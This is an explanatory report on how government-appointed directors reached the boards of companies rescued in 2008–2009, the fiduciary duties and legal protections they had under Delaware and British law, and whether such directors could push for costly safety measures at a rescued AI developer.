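# Government-appointed directors on the boards of rescued firms, and whether they could put safety first at an AI company

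## What is a government-appointed director, and how does a rescue put one on a board?

A government-appointed director is a company board member chosen by a government or a body acting for it. In the United States, such directors joined the boards of large private companies during the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009, when federal agencies put public money into banks, an insurer, carmakers and the two firms at the centre of the mortgage market. Eight companies received more than $447 billion between them. By the summer of 2010, the government had designated 38 of the 92 members of their boards, according to *Financial Assistance* (2010), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress.

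Public officials had picked those 38 directors, and public money was at stake. But the directors were legally expected to serve the businesses they helped direct, most of which had other owners too.

### Boards, shareholders and duties

A company's shareholders put up its capital but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive, decides whether to pay a dividend, approves large transactions and oversees the managers. The eight boards GAO looked at had between nine and fifteen members. Each share of common stock, the ordinary kind, normally carries one vote, so whoever holds more than half the votes can decide who sits on the board. The law calls that owner a controlling shareholder and the others minority shareholders. Holders of preferred stock have first claim to dividends but usually cannot vote.

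Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its shareholders. Care requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and loyalty requires them to put the company's interest ahead of their own and ahead of the wishes of whoever arranged their appointment. Shareholders can sue directors who breach this duty.

Minority shareholders rely on this duty most, because they can be outvoted. If a controlling shareholder makes the company overpay for something from another business the shareholder owns, the minority can sell its shares, probably at a loss, or go to court. For that reason, the law also binds the controlling shareholder. The law professor J.W. Verret noted in *The U.S. Government as Control Shareholder of the Financial and Automotive Sector* that a controlling shareholder that uses its influence in ways that harm the others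 becomes liable to them. He added that the federal government could probably escape this liability through sovereign immunity, the rule that a government can be sued only where it has consented to be.

### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came first. Congress had chartered both as profit-making corporations with private shareholders to keep money flowing into home loans. By September 2008, they had $5.4 trillion in obligations outstanding and their finances were getting worse. On September 6, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), a regulator that Congress had created that July, placed them in conservatorship, a legal state in which a public agency takes over the powers of a company's directors and shareholders while the company keeps operating. The Treasury agreed to cover their losses in return for senior preferred stock and warrants (options to buy shares at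 a set price) for up to 79.9 percent of each firm's common stock.

Nine days later the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and the insurer American International Group (AIG) lost its last prospect of private support. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York offered AIG a credit line of up to $85 billion and received the right to preferred stock carrying about 80 percent of the votes. Herbert Allison, in *Written Testimony of Herbert M. Allison, Jr*, told a House subcommittee that officials had gone into the preceding weekend with no intention of supporting AIG. FHFA had made Allison chief executive of Fannie Mae before he moved to the Treasury to run its bailout programme.

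Congress authorised that programme, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), in October 2008, with up to $700 billion to spend. Its largest part, the Capital Purchase Program, put almost $205 billion into 707 financial institutions by the end of 2009, according to GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program*. Some were giants like Citigroup, and many were small banks. Officials also used TARP to lend to General Motors (GM) and Chrysler. In March 2009, while the government was still only a lender, the Treasury's auto team asked for GM's chief executive to be replaced. GM went through bankruptcy that summer, and the Treasury came out with 60.8 percent of the new company's common stock. A health-care fund for union retirees received 17.5 percent, Canadian governments 11.7 percent and the old company's bondholders 10 percent.

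Government ownership "was not a goal of TARP", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*. In the spring of 2009 the administration published principles for managing the stakes it acquired. The government would be a "reluctant shareholder" and sell as soon as practical. It would stay out of daily management, put no government employees on boards, and vote its shares only on core matters, including the election of directors. Choosing directors therefore became the main influence the government kept over a firm once a rescue was under way.

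### Five routes to a seat

The simplest way for a government to appoint directors is to hold a majority of the ordinary votes. As GM's majority owner, the Treasury designated ten of its thirteen directors. Five of the ten had sat on the board of the old, bankrupt GM, which suggests the Treasury wanted only a partial break with the old company. The Canadian government's holding company and the retirees' fund named one director each. The Treasury also gave up part of its power in advance by committing to vote, once GM's shares were trading publicly, for candidates who emerged from an agreed nomination process.

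At AIG, the New York Fed put its preferred stock in the AIG Credit Facility Trust, whose three trustees were independent of both the Fed and the Treasury and had authority to elect or remove directors. The Treasury was the trust's beneficiary but did not control its votes, as Allison stressed to Congress. The trustees worked with AIG's board to recruit new members, six according to the body of GAO's review and five according to a note in it. GAO left these recruits out of its count of 38, which would have been higher if it had included everyone whom a body acting for the government had helped to choose.

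Preferred stock can also carry a right to elect directors that takes effect only if the company stops paying dividends. In the bank programme, the shares had no vote in ordinary board elections, but after a sixth missed dividend payment the Treasury could nominate up to two directors. The U.S. Treasury's *Frequently Asked Questions Capital Purchase Program (CPP)* set out the procedure. The Treasury might first send an observer to board meetings. It would then consider whether new directors could contribute anything, giving priority to banks in which it had invested more than $25 million. Candidates would come from lists compiled by search firms. The bank would pay the directors, who would serve until the Treasury replaced them or lost its right to nominate because the bank had paid what it owed.

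According to the same document, these directors "will not represent Treasury" and would owe the bank's shareholders the same duties as any other director. They could not make the bank pay the missed dividends that had led to their appointment, because that decision belonged to the whole board. Banks still seem to have disliked the prospect of having them. *The carrot and the stick*, a study of the programme, found a sharp break in missed payments at five, one short of the trigger. AIG's agreement with the Treasury had a similar clause. AIG did not pay, and in April 2010 the Treasury designated two directors.

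A contract can give a government board seats whether or not the company pays its dividends, and the number of seats need not match the government's shareholding. The Treasury held only 9.9 percent of Chrysler, but the operating agreement of June 2009 let it name three of nine directors, and those three chose a fourth. Under the agreement, the Treasury's share of the board would shrink as Fiat, the Italian carmaker taking over Chrysler, increased its stake. At GMAC, the car-loan company that later became Ally Financial, the Treasury could appoint two directors when it held 35 percent of the common stock and two more when it reached 56.3 percent. At Citigroup, the Treasury at one point owned a third of the company but had no directors of its own.

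Shareholders do not elect directors in a conservatorship. FHFA's *Questions and Answers on Conservatorship* (2008) explains that the powers of directors, officers and shareholders pass to the conservator. FHFA then chose new boards for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, keeping three of the old directors at each for continuity. It delegated some of its authority to the boards and can take it back at any time. Freddie Mac says its board has four to thirteen members and may fill its own vacancies, subject to the conservator's review. GAO counted all ten directors at each firm, including the holdovers, as the government's and described them as serving on behalf of the conservator, a description that would not fit GM's directors.

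The table sets the main cases side by side. The numbers of directors are GAO's, as of June 30, 2010.

| Firm | Government's stake | Route to the board | Government-appointed directors | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | Preferred stock convertible into 79.8% of the common stock; 92% of the common stock by January 2011 | Votes held by an independent trust; preferred stock after missed dividends | 2 of 13, without the trustees' recruits | 2012 |
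| General Motors | 60.8% of the common stock | Majority of votes, with a shareholder agreement | 10 of 13 | 2013 |
| Fannie Mae | Senior preferred stock; warrants for up to 79.9% of the common stock | Conservatorship | 10 of 10 | None |
| Freddie Mac | Senior preferred stock; warrants for up to 79.9% of the common stock | Conservatorship | 10 of 10 | None |
| Smaller banks | Mostly nonvoting preferred stock | Preferred stock after six missed payments | Up to 2 at each bank | Bank by bank, with auctions from 2012 |

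The government exited these firms at very different speeds. AIG's trust ended in January 2011, when its holding became common stock and passed to the Treasury (New York Fed, *FRBNY Ends AIG Assistance with Full Repayment*, 2011). The Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012 and reported a gain of $22.7 billion on the $182.3 billion that it and the Federal Reserve had committed (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Now Owns Zero Shares of AIG Common Stock*). It lost money on GM, having recouped $39 billion of $49.5 billion when it sold its last shares in December 2013 (CNNMoney, 2013). On the bank programme, the government recovered $197.2 billion of its $204.9 billion principal, not counting dividends and other income, according to the bailout's special inspector general (SIGTARP, *The Legacy of TARP's Bank Bailout Known as the Capital Purchase Program*, 2018).

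Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac remain under government oversight. In October 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected to address their ownership "next year or the year after", according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. A month later Pascus (2026) reported in *How the push to privatization fell apart* that the effort to remove them from that oversight had dissipated. How long a government keeps its stake matters if it wants more from its directors than repayment, because its say over a board tends to lapse with the stake. At AIG and GM the stake lasted about four years, a short time to change how a company handles risk.

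### Recovery and safety

In this report, a safety priority is a decision that lowers the risk of harm to people outside the company at an expected cost to its shareholders. Replacing a faulty car part is a safety priority only if paying claims would cost the carmaker less, because otherwise the replacement also serves its shareholders. Holding back a profitable AI model for another six months of testing is a safety priority if no law requires the delay and the developer expects to lose more than it saves.

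The rescues of 2008 and 2009 had other aims, which Allison gave as financial stability and the protection of taxpayers. Stability greatly benefits outsiders, but the government secured it by keeping the companies alive and returning them to profit, which their remaining shareholders also wanted. Once the Treasury owned stock, taxpayers' interest was largely the value of that stock. A safety measure that cost GM's owners $100 million would have cost the Treasury about $61 million, so an official thinking purely as an investor would have had the same reason to object as any minority shareholder.

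Officials did not always think purely as investors. Verret (2010), in *The Bailout Through a Public Choice Lens*, collected press reports of political pressure on rescued firms. When GM dropped a contract with a Montana palladium mine for a cheaper supplier abroad, the state's congressional delegation pressed it to reinstate the contract. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had instructions to prioritise lowering households' mortgage payments, even at some risk to the government's own stake. Verret is a critic of the bailouts and chose his cases to show favours to interest groups. None of the cases concerned safety, and the pressure over the mine came from Congress, not from GM's board. But the cases do show that a government with a controlling stake can push a company towards goals its other shareholders would not choose.

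Law professors disagreed about what to do about that. Verret favoured independent trustees as a buffer against politics, while Emma Coleman Jordan proposed "public directors" who would answer directly to the government. Safety makes the choice harder, because a buffer against a senator trying to protect a mine would also block an official who wants more testing before a dangerous product goes on sale.

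Suppose a government rescues an AI developer and gains board seats by one of these five routes, while other investors still hold shares. Could the directors it chooses press for safety when safety costs the other shareholders money?

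## To whom does a government-appointed director owe duties, and who can enforce them?

GM, GMAC, Citigroup and AIG were all Delaware corporations, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are now, so Delaware law is the starting point. Under it, a director owes the same fiduciary duties to the company and all its shareholders, regardless of who chose that director. *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder* (Kahan and Rock, 2010) quotes a 1987 Delaware decision that rejects any special duty to the class of shareholders who elected a particular director. A director whom the Treasury picked for GM therefore owed the same duties to the Treasury as to a former bondholder with a few shares.

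*The Representative Director Problem*, by the lawyer Cyril Moscow, points out that venture capitalists, controlling shareholders and holders of preferred stock elect directors to protect their own interests, while accepted doctrine requires those directors to be loyal to all shareholders. Moscow wanted a more realistic rule, but Delaware's courts have kept the strict one and dealt with its difficulties case by case.

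### Two cases on divided loyalty

*Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) concerned people who sat on two boards. The Signal Companies owned 50.5 percent of UOP and in 1978 bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two Signal directors who also sat on UOP's board had used UOP's information to prepare a study for Signal. The study concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal. The two directors did not show it to UOP's other directors or to the minority shareholders, who would have received about $17 million more at $24. The Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the minority. It held that a person on the boards of both a parent and its subsidiary owes the same duty to each, and that there is "no 'safe harbor' for such divided loyalties in Delaware". Directors on both sides of a deal must prove its "entire fairness", which covers both the price and how they reached it.

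Kahan and Rock note that the court qualified its strong language by pointing out that the companies had set up no independent group to negotiate and that the conflicted directors had not stayed out of the matter entirely. Boards have since used both precautions to protect deals of this kind. A government-appointed director can likewise leave the room when the board discusses a contract with the government, but that is little use to a government that wanted someone present for those discussions.

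*In re Trados* (2013) concerned directors connected to preferred shareholders. Trados made translation software, and its venture-capital investors held preferred stock that entitled them to $57.9 million before common shareholders received anything. In 2005 the board sold the company for $60 million. Managers received $7.8 million under a bonus plan the board had adopted to encourage a sale, and the preferred shareholders received the remaining $52.2 million. The common shareholders got nothing, and one of them sued.

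J. Travis Laster, a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, decided the case. He reasoned that preferred shareholders' special rights are contractual, and that once the company has honoured the contract, directors should generally favour the common shareholders when the two groups' interests differ. He found that six of the seven directors had conflicts of interest and that the board had not dealt fairly with the common shareholders. The directors still won because the common stock had been worth nothing before the sale, so it was fair for its holders to receive nothing.

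The directors the Treasury could appoint to a bank's board after six missed dividends were in much the same position as the venture capitalists' directors at Trados. The Treasury held preferred stock and stood to gain from early repayment, whereas the common shareholders might have done better if the bank kept the money and recovered. Under *Trados*, a director who pushed for a quick sale of the bank to repay the Treasury could be in breach of duty, even though the missed dividends were the reason for the appointment.

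### What the director may tell the government

The Signal directors also misused information in their study. Directors can see almost all of a company's records and must keep what they learn confidential. Delaware's courts relax this duty of confidentiality for some directors who have a sponsor. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) the Court of Chancery held that a shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as its designee on the board, provided everyone understands that the designee acts as the shareholder's representative. In *Icahn Partners v. deSouza* (2024) the same court refused to extend this to a director nominated by the investor Carl Icahn's funds. The funds had no contractual right to the seat and too few votes to fill it by themselves.

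A government with 60.8 percent of the votes, as the Treasury had at GM, could fill board seats by itself, but the directors it chose might not be free to report back to it. The assurances that the Treasury's bank directors would not represent it, and that no government employees would sit on boards, were meant to calm fears of political control, but they also weaken any claim that directors may do so. If a government-appointed director at an AI company learned that an unreleased model was more dangerous than regulators believed, the director might have no right to tell the officials who made the appointment unless a law or the rescue agreement provided for it.

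Granting that right could give the government an unfair advantage over the shareholders to whom the director owes a duty. Verret warned in *Treasury Inc* that the Treasury was free to trade its shares on inside information, which would be a crime for most investors. A director's reports could supply that information.

### What a director risks

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not usually ask whether a board's decision was wise if the directors were informed, acted in good faith and had no personal conflict. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation statute also allows a company's charter to free directors from paying damages for carelessness. Large companies almost always include this protection, which cannot cover disloyalty or bad faith.

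Bad faith includes more than dishonesty. The Delaware Supreme Court has held that directors may lack good faith if they intentionally act for some purpose other than the company's best interests. A government-appointed director who voted for a measure because the Treasury wanted it, while believing it was bad for the company, would fit that description, even if the Treasury's reasons were admirable. Directors still have room to favour safety, because there are often honest arguments that it also benefits the company, but they have to believe those arguments.

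British courts have used blunter language. In *Kuwait Asia Bank* (1990) the Privy Council, the court of final appeal for some Commonwealth countries, held that two directors whom a bank had nominated to a New Zealand company were bound to ignore the bank's interests and wishes. By contrast, the American lawyers Veasey, a former chief justice of Delaware, and Di Guglielmo, in a passage that Kahan and Rock quote, would let such directors openly argue their sponsor's case, as long as they try to persuade colleagues that it matches the company's interests.

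In *Hawkes v Cuddy* (2009), the English Court of Appeal accepted that nominee directors may take their sponsor's interests into account if they genuinely believe the decision is best for the company. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment, but they may follow restrictions that the company's constitution authorises. A rescued British company could therefore use its constitution to limit what its directors may do. Without such a provision, a nominee who simply followed a minister's instructions would breach the duty of independent judgment.

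### When the controlling shareholder is the government

These rules all concern the director, but minority shareholders at an ordinary company can also sue the controlling shareholder, who made the demand and normally has more money than the director. Kahan and Rock explain what happens to that protection when the controlling shareholder is the federal government.

Kahan and Rock start with a private owner who has 60 percent of one company and 80 percent of another, and who makes the first give the second a contract on generous terms. Each $100 this transfers to the second company costs him $60 and brings him $80. The first company's minority shareholders lose $40 and have a good case. He must show that the contract was entirely fair, unless independent directors or the other shareholders have properly approved it. A judge can block the contract or award damages. In 2010, when Kahan and Rock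 were writing, independent approval only shifted the burden of proof to the minority shareholders, and the court still reviewed the contract for fairness.

Kahan and Rock then replace the owner with the Treasury, and the companies with a car-loan firm and a carmaker that closely resemble GMAC and GM. The Treasury presses the loan firm to lend cheaply to the carmaker, its dealers and its customers. Because of sovereign immunity, the minority shareholders can't begin with Delaware law. They must go to federal court and find a statute that allows the claim, and Kahan and Rock examine the three main candidates.

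| Federal statute | What Congress allowed | Obstacle for a minority shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Tort Claims Act | Damages for civil wrongs by the government | Disloyalty to shareholders may not count as such a wrong, and Congress exempted discretionary decisions |
| Tucker Act | Money claims based on the Constitution, a federal law or regulation, or a contract with the government | The shareholder must find a right somewhere else, because this statute creates none |
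| Administrative Procedure Act | Court orders against unlawful agency action, without damages | The government can argue that the bailout law left the decision to the Treasury |

None of the three laws was written for shareholder disputes. Kahan and Rock argue that each suit would need a court to extend existing law, though they do not claim that every suit must fail. They thought no rational lawyer would take the tort claim for a share of the winnings, even if the breach of loyalty were clear.

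Suits are most likely to survive against people whom immunity does not cover. Directors who are not federal employees, for example, can still be held liable in Delaware's courts. In Kahan and Rock's example, the Treasury nominated two of the loan firm's seven directors. Those two explain how much the cheap loans matter to the Treasury and the public. The other five discuss the value of the government's goodwill, and the board approves the loans unanimously.

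If the directors knew that the loans were bad for the firm and gave in to pressure, they arguably acted in bad faith and could owe damages. They would reply that a weak company is better off keeping the government happy, because the government regulates it and perhaps will have to bail it out again. Delaware's courts had not settled whether this defence works. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994) the Delaware Supreme Court gave no weight to independent directors' approval of a merger after the controlling shareholder had threatened to make a lower offer directly to shareholders, but it did not rule on whether those directors had acted in good faith.

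The Treasury's two nominees act properly when they accurately report the Treasury's views, which the board ought to know. Their votes alone are also unlikely to make them liable, because the loans would have passed without them. That reasoning helps nominees who are a minority on the board and have independent colleagues to persuade. At GM, the Treasury had designated ten of the thirteen directors, so their votes would have decided the matter.

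Minority shareholders could also challenge the loans themselves rather than the directors' conduct. Even if every director is safe from damages, a court can block a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder that is not entirely fair. Kahan and Rock considered such a challenge plausible, but Delaware has since made it harder. A 2025 amendment to its corporation statute protects most such deals if a committee of disinterested directors approves them in good faith or the disinterested shareholders vote for them. In the example, the five directors without ties to the Treasury might be able to give that committee approval.

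Officials can bypass the board by calling the chief executive. Barney Frank, a Massachusetts congressman, phoned GM's chief about a parts warehouse in his state that the company planned to close, and it stayed open. A chief executive who gives in to keep the job is more exposed to damages than a director. In 2010 company charters could not protect officers from them. Delaware has let charters give officers some protection since 2022, but not in suits brought on the company's behalf, which most of these would be. Before bringing such a suit, shareholders must generally ask the board to bring it, unless they can cast doubt on the independence of at least half the directors.

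In any of these cases, a Delaware judge would be ruling on national economic policy. Kahan and Rock advised the state's courts to avoid that, because Congress could replace state corporate law with a federal system if a Delaware judge blocked a rescue, and the state earns a good deal from being the legal home of so many companies. They proposed that judges use the procedural rule on indispensable parties, which allows a judge to dismiss a suit if the Treasury is indispensable and minority shareholders cannot bring it into a Delaware court. No court had ruled on such a case, but there was a recent precedent for caution. In 2008 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve pressed for the sale of the investment bank Bear Stearns. A Delaware judge put a challenge to the sale on hold and left the matter to a New York court.

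Kahan and Rock (2011) extended the argument in a longer article, also titled *When the Government is the Controlling Shareholder*. They concluded that Delaware's restrictions on controlling shareholders are "largely displaced, but hardly replaced" by federal law. They also looked at ways to limit political interference in advance, including nonvoting stock, independent directors, trusts and separate management companies. In their summary of the article, they wrote that none of these gives the other shareholders robust protection. That left a choice between inventing new forms of accountability and ending government ownership quickly.

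Legal risk is unevenly divided, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a government will use its board seats for safety. The Treasury can press for a costly measure at little legal risk to itself, while its appointees bear the risk. They can reduce it by telling colleagues what the Treasury wants and then voting as they would have anyway.

A controlling shareholder has more freedom than a director even without immunity. Laster (2024), in *The Distinctive Fiduciary Duties That Stockholder Controllers Owe*, reviewed Delaware's decisions and found that courts often describe the two sets of duties as identical but apply them differently. Directors must try in good faith to do what is best for the company and its shareholders, while a controlling shareholder only has to avoid harming them knowingly, intentionally or through gross negligence, and may decline to vote. So a government that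 controlled an AI company and objected to selling it to a careless buyer could refuse to vote for the sale, but its directors could reject the buyer only if they believed that was best for the company.

### Verret's remedies

Verret published *Treasury Inc.* in 2009, while the government was still acquiring its stakes. He was more certain than Kahan and Rock about immunity. After considering several ways around it, he concluded that the bailout law and the securities statutes together ruled out any meaningful challenge. He also thought the Treasury controlled more companies than its ownership percentages suggested, probably including large banks in which it held only preferred stock. The administration had promised to be a hands-off owner, but Verret pointed out that no outsider could enforce the promise and that breaking it carried no penalty.

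He proposed three changes. The Treasury should take options that it could sell but never exercise, so that it would share in a recovery without voting. It should put any shares it did hold into trusts legally obliged to maximise long-term shareholder value, and Congress should waive immunity so that shareholders could enforce that obligation. A binding schedule for selling the shares should prevent insider trading and set an end date for the Treasury's ownership. Senators Warner and Corker introduced a bill based on the trust proposal. The trust that actually held the government's AIG stake had its own standard of conduct, set by an agreement with the New York Fed.

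Verret's remedies would protect minority shareholders better than anything that existed in 2009, but they would also keep a government from using its stake for public aims such as safety. If a government rescued a company to promote safety, the trust would need to impose another duty, and minority shareholders would have good reason to want compensation for it.

### Railway directors and satellite directors

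Congress put public directors on private boards long before 2008. In 1862 it chartered the Union Pacific Railroad to build part of the line to the Pacific, supported it with land grants and government bonds, and let the President appoint two of its directors. Two years later Congress raised the number to five, alongside fifteen directors elected by shareholders, and required at least one government director on every committee. The five were to inspect the line, built or unbuilt, as often as necessary, and to answer the Secretary of the Interior's questions about the company's condition and management. They therefore had a statutory reporting line, which a modern designee may lack. They did not have to own stock, although other directors needed fifty shares, and the board they were supposed to watch set their pay.

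The government directors did not prevent the Crédit Mobilier scandal. The insiders who ran the Union Pacific hired Crédit Mobilier, a construction company they also owned, and overpaid it at the railway's expense. One of the government directors, the New York congressman James Brooks, had obtained Crédit Mobilier shares, held in his son-in-law's name. In 1873 the House of Representatives censured him for using his positions as congressman and government director to get them. One corrupt director does not prove that the arrangement was hopeless, but the five government directors on a board of twenty could report self-dealing, not stop it, and their reports were useful only if the Secretary of the Interior acted on them.

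Congress tried a later and more cautious experiment with government-appointed directors in 1962, when it created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, to build and run the American part of a global satellite system. Comsat was to be a profit-making company and expressly not a government agency. Telephone and telegraph companies elected six of its fifteen directors, the other shareholders elected six, and the President appointed three, with the Senate's consent, for three-year terms.

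These seats came out of a political bargain. In Comsat History's interview *Lee Loevinger*, a former official recalled that the Senate had nearly reached an impasse over the bill when he suggested letting the President appoint some, but not all, of the directors. He believed the idea probably did as much as any other single factor to break the deadlock, though he claimed no great credit for it.

Congress did not explain what the President's three directors were for. The economist Harvey Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, listed the public aims behind Comsat as rapid growth, widely shared benefits and private ownership, and showed that they conflicted. For example, serving poor countries with little traffic could raise prices for everyone else. The sections of the law on the board gave the President's directors no special duty to weigh these aims and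 no duty to report to anyone. With three votes in fifteen, they could argue for unprofitable routes but not require them. Yet Levin thought the law relied mainly on the company's internal organisation to keep its power in check, with outside regulation of its rates and purchasing as a further safeguard.

Levin also recorded doubts at the time about whether the United States could deny responsibility for what the company did abroad if the President had chosen three of its directors, and whether small investors would take the appointments as an official endorsement of the stock. A government with directors on an AI company's board would face versions of both questions after an accident, and it might be blamed for decisions on which its directors had been outvoted.

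### Does a healthy company serve both masters?

Some people who have worked on both sides think the conflict is exaggerated, because public officials and shareholders both want a rescued company to survive and repay its debts. Mary Schapiro, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued this at a panel that accompanied *The Government's giant shadow in the boardroom* (Elson and Goossen, 2016). She disliked having government representatives on boards but thought that regulators and directors of financial firms had much in common. Regulators who stop a bank from paying a dividend may annoy its managers but leave the bank stronger.

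Some evidence for this comes from companies that the United States seized from enemy owners in the Second World War. *The Government as a Shareholder* (Kole and Mulherin, 1997) found that their performance did not differ significantly from that of private firms in the same industries. But the government was holding these businesses until it could dispose of them, and had no strong reason to run them differently. The result shows that public ownership need not damage a company, but it is weaker evidence about how a company would perform under an owner who wants something expensive.

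Charles Elson, a corporate-governance scholar, and his co-author took the opposite view, that a government-appointed director was in an "impossible position", bound by law to increase shareholder value and by appointment to meet political expectations. This is too strong as a general claim, since most decisions at a rescued company do not bring the two into conflict. They did conflict in Elson's own example, the pressure on GM to keep facilities open.

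Another panellist, the banking lawyer Michael Wiseman, described a conflict closer to the one over safety. Bank regulators had begun to ask whether a bank was run in a way that protected the whole financial system, as well as whether the bank itself was sound. A bank might have to hold more capital than its owners would choose, because its failure would hurt other people. Wiseman thought that the more regulators pursued such goals, the more tension there would be with the bank's shareholders. Putting safety first at an AI company creates the same kind of conflict. The conflict would remain even if the company were healthy, because the harm prevented would mostly have fallen on people who own none of its shares.

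The conflict is also sharper once the company has recovered. Collins Seitz, a Delaware Supreme Court justice who had earlier represented AIG's board, told the same panel that when a company is close to collapse, the directors' duty is in practice to do what the government wants, because survival benefits everyone. After the company recovers, he said, a government shareholder can still tell the board what to do, but Delaware's fiduciary principles are poorly suited to the situation. An AI developer that accepted strict testing as a condition of the rescue money could defend the decision as necessary for its survival. If the government's directors first asked for the same testing three years later, when the company was profitable and a competitor was about to release its own model, they would need a different justification.

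## Whom did the trustees who controlled AIG serve?

From March 2009 to January 2011, three private citizens held nearly 80 percent of the votes at AIG, enough to replace the whole board. They had not paid for the shares and had no claim on the profits. An agreement with the New York Fed set out whom they were to serve, but members of Congress, a law professor and several judges disagreed about what it meant.

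### Why the New York Fed used a trust

The Federal Reserve Board approved AIG's rescue loan on September 16, 2008, on condition that the government receive 79.9 percent of the company's equity. All but one of AIG's directors voted that day to accept the terms, which they thought unfavourable but better than bankruptcy, according to Prost (2017) in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States*, the appeals ruling on the rescue. Nobody had yet decided who would hold the government's shares.

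The New York Fed was an awkward candidate to hold the controlling stake in AIG because it helped run monetary policy, supervised banks and was about to become AIG's main creditor. "The owner and the lender don't always have the same interest," testified Scott Alvarez, then the Federal Reserve Board's general counsel. A lender mainly wants to be repaid, while an owner may accept more risk in the hope of a higher share price.

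There was also doubt about whether the Fed or the Treasury could legally hold the shares. The New Bagehot Project's *The Rescue of American International Group Module F*, a Yale case study, quotes a 2010 interview in which Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's general counsel, said that neither had the authority. Baxter later testified that such a statement did not match his views, and Alvarez told the Yale researchers there was "a good argument that we could". Congress had given the Treasury no money for AIG shares until the bailout law of October 2008, three months before the New York Fed signed the trust agreement. By then, though, the loan contract had already promised the stock to a trust, and officials still wanted to keep the votes away from both the lender and the administration.

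AIG issued 100,000 preferred shares to the trust on March 4, 2009, for $500,000 and the New York Fed's commitment to lend. The shares carried votes and dividends as if the trust had already converted them into common stock. The transfer took almost six months because AIG operated in every state and about 140 foreign jurisdictions, each with its own rules on a change of control. Any dividends or sale proceeds would go into the government's general fund.

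Accounts of this stake put it at either 79.9 or 77.9 percent, and both figures are correct. The stake was originally 79.9 percent. In November 2008, the Treasury put $40 billion of TARP money into AIG and received a different class of preferred stock and a warrant for 2 percent of the common stock. The government then cut the trust's portion to 77.9 percent, so that the government's potential holding, including the warrant, stayed at 79.9 percent. At 80 percent, it would have had to include AIG in its own balance sheet. The judges who later ruled on the rescue used the 79.9 percent figure throughout.

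### What the agreement required

The New York Fed chose the trustees after consulting the Treasury, considering their experience in business and public service. Jill Considine had chaired the company that processes most American securities trades and had recently left the New York Fed's own board. Chester Feldberg had worked at the New York Fed for 36 years before chairing Barclays' American business. Douglas Foshee ran the energy company El Paso and chaired the board of the Dallas Fed's Houston branch. Peter Langerman, a fund manager, had replaced Foshee by February 2010. Each trustee earned $100,000 a year.

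Under section 3.03(a) of the New York Fed's *AIG Credit Facility Trust Agreement* (2009), a trustee was not liable for a decision made in good faith if the trustee reasonably believed that it followed the agreement and was "in or not opposed to the best interests of the Treasury", and had no reasonable cause to think it unlawful. This standard of conduct was loose, because trustees needed to believe only that a vote would not hurt the Treasury. The standard did not mention AIG's other shareholders, and section 6.02 gave no rights to anyone except the agreement's parties, the New York Fed and the trustees.

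The trustees told Congress that their job was to maximise the value of the stock. The agreement made that a firm goal only when they sold it. Section 2.05 required a written plan to dispose of the shares "in a value maximizing manner", and to do so within a reasonable time after AIG had repaid the New York Fed and the Treasury had given up its own preferred stock. On voting, section 2.04(d) only gave them the New York Fed's opinion that repaying the government and running AIG without disrupting financial markets were both "consistent with maximizing the value of the Trust Stock".

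The trust agreement came closest to a safety priority in its concern for the financial system. A disorderly collapse at AIG would have hurt firms and people who owned none of its shares, and the New York Fed wanted the company run with them in mind. But it did not ask the trustees to give up any share value to protect them, and it assumed the trustees would never have to. Before the trust began, the trustees sent Baxter a memorandum pointing out that the goals might conflict. The government answered that the goals did not bind them. If the goals had conflicted, the three trustees would have had to choose between AIG's share price and the stability of the financial system, under a standard that allowed either choice.

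Section 2.04(c) required the trustees to vote for four changes to AIG's charter and the terms of its stock. One raised the number of common shares AIG could issue from 5 billion to 19 billion. This would make room for the trust to convert its preferred stock, which would dilute every other shareholder.

The rest of the agreement divided control between the trustees and the New York Fed.

| Matter | Trustees | New York Fed |
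|---|---|---|
| Electing AIG's directors (2.04) | Free choice, except for anyone who had been a director, officer or senior employee of the New York Fed or the Treasury within the past year | No vote |
| Selling the shares (2.05) | Wrote the plan | Had to approve every sale, after consulting the Treasury |
| Removing a trustee (3.02) | Two could remove the third if they agreed it was best for the trust | Could disqualify a trustee it reasonably judged untrustworthy or derelict; chose every successor |
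| Lawsuits against the trust (2.07) | Could veto a settlement that made them personally liable | Controlled the defence |
| Information (2.04 and 4.01) | Could ask for what the New York Fed knew as lender | Received minutes, regular reports and copies of what AIG sent the trustees |

The trustees had to act together, by majority vote if they could not agree. If only two were available for an urgent vote and they disagreed, they had to follow the recommendation of most of AIG's independent directors, so the board would in effect have decided how its own controlling shareholder voted.

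### Verret's objections and the New York Fed's answer

J.W. Verret was then pressing Congress to put all the government's stakes in trusts, but he disliked the AIG trust. In *Flaws in the AIG Trust Agreement*, Verret (2009) told the House oversight committee that he had no complaint about the trustees themselves, but feared that the Treasury would copy the agreement for Citigroup and other banks.

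He objected first that the standard in section 3.03(a) served the Treasury and not the taxpayer. If trustees owed their duty to the Treasury, he argued, an administration could define that duty to suit itself, and the trust would no longer be a buffer against politics. He cited government-owned Italian banks that charged lower interest rates in the politically important south, and imagined American banks doing the same in battleground states.

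After the hearing, Verret (2009) added in *Flaws in the AIG Trust* that the agreement defined "Treasury Department" but not "Treasury". The trustees had replied that they understood their duty as maximising the taxpayers' investment, but Verret said the agreement did not require that.

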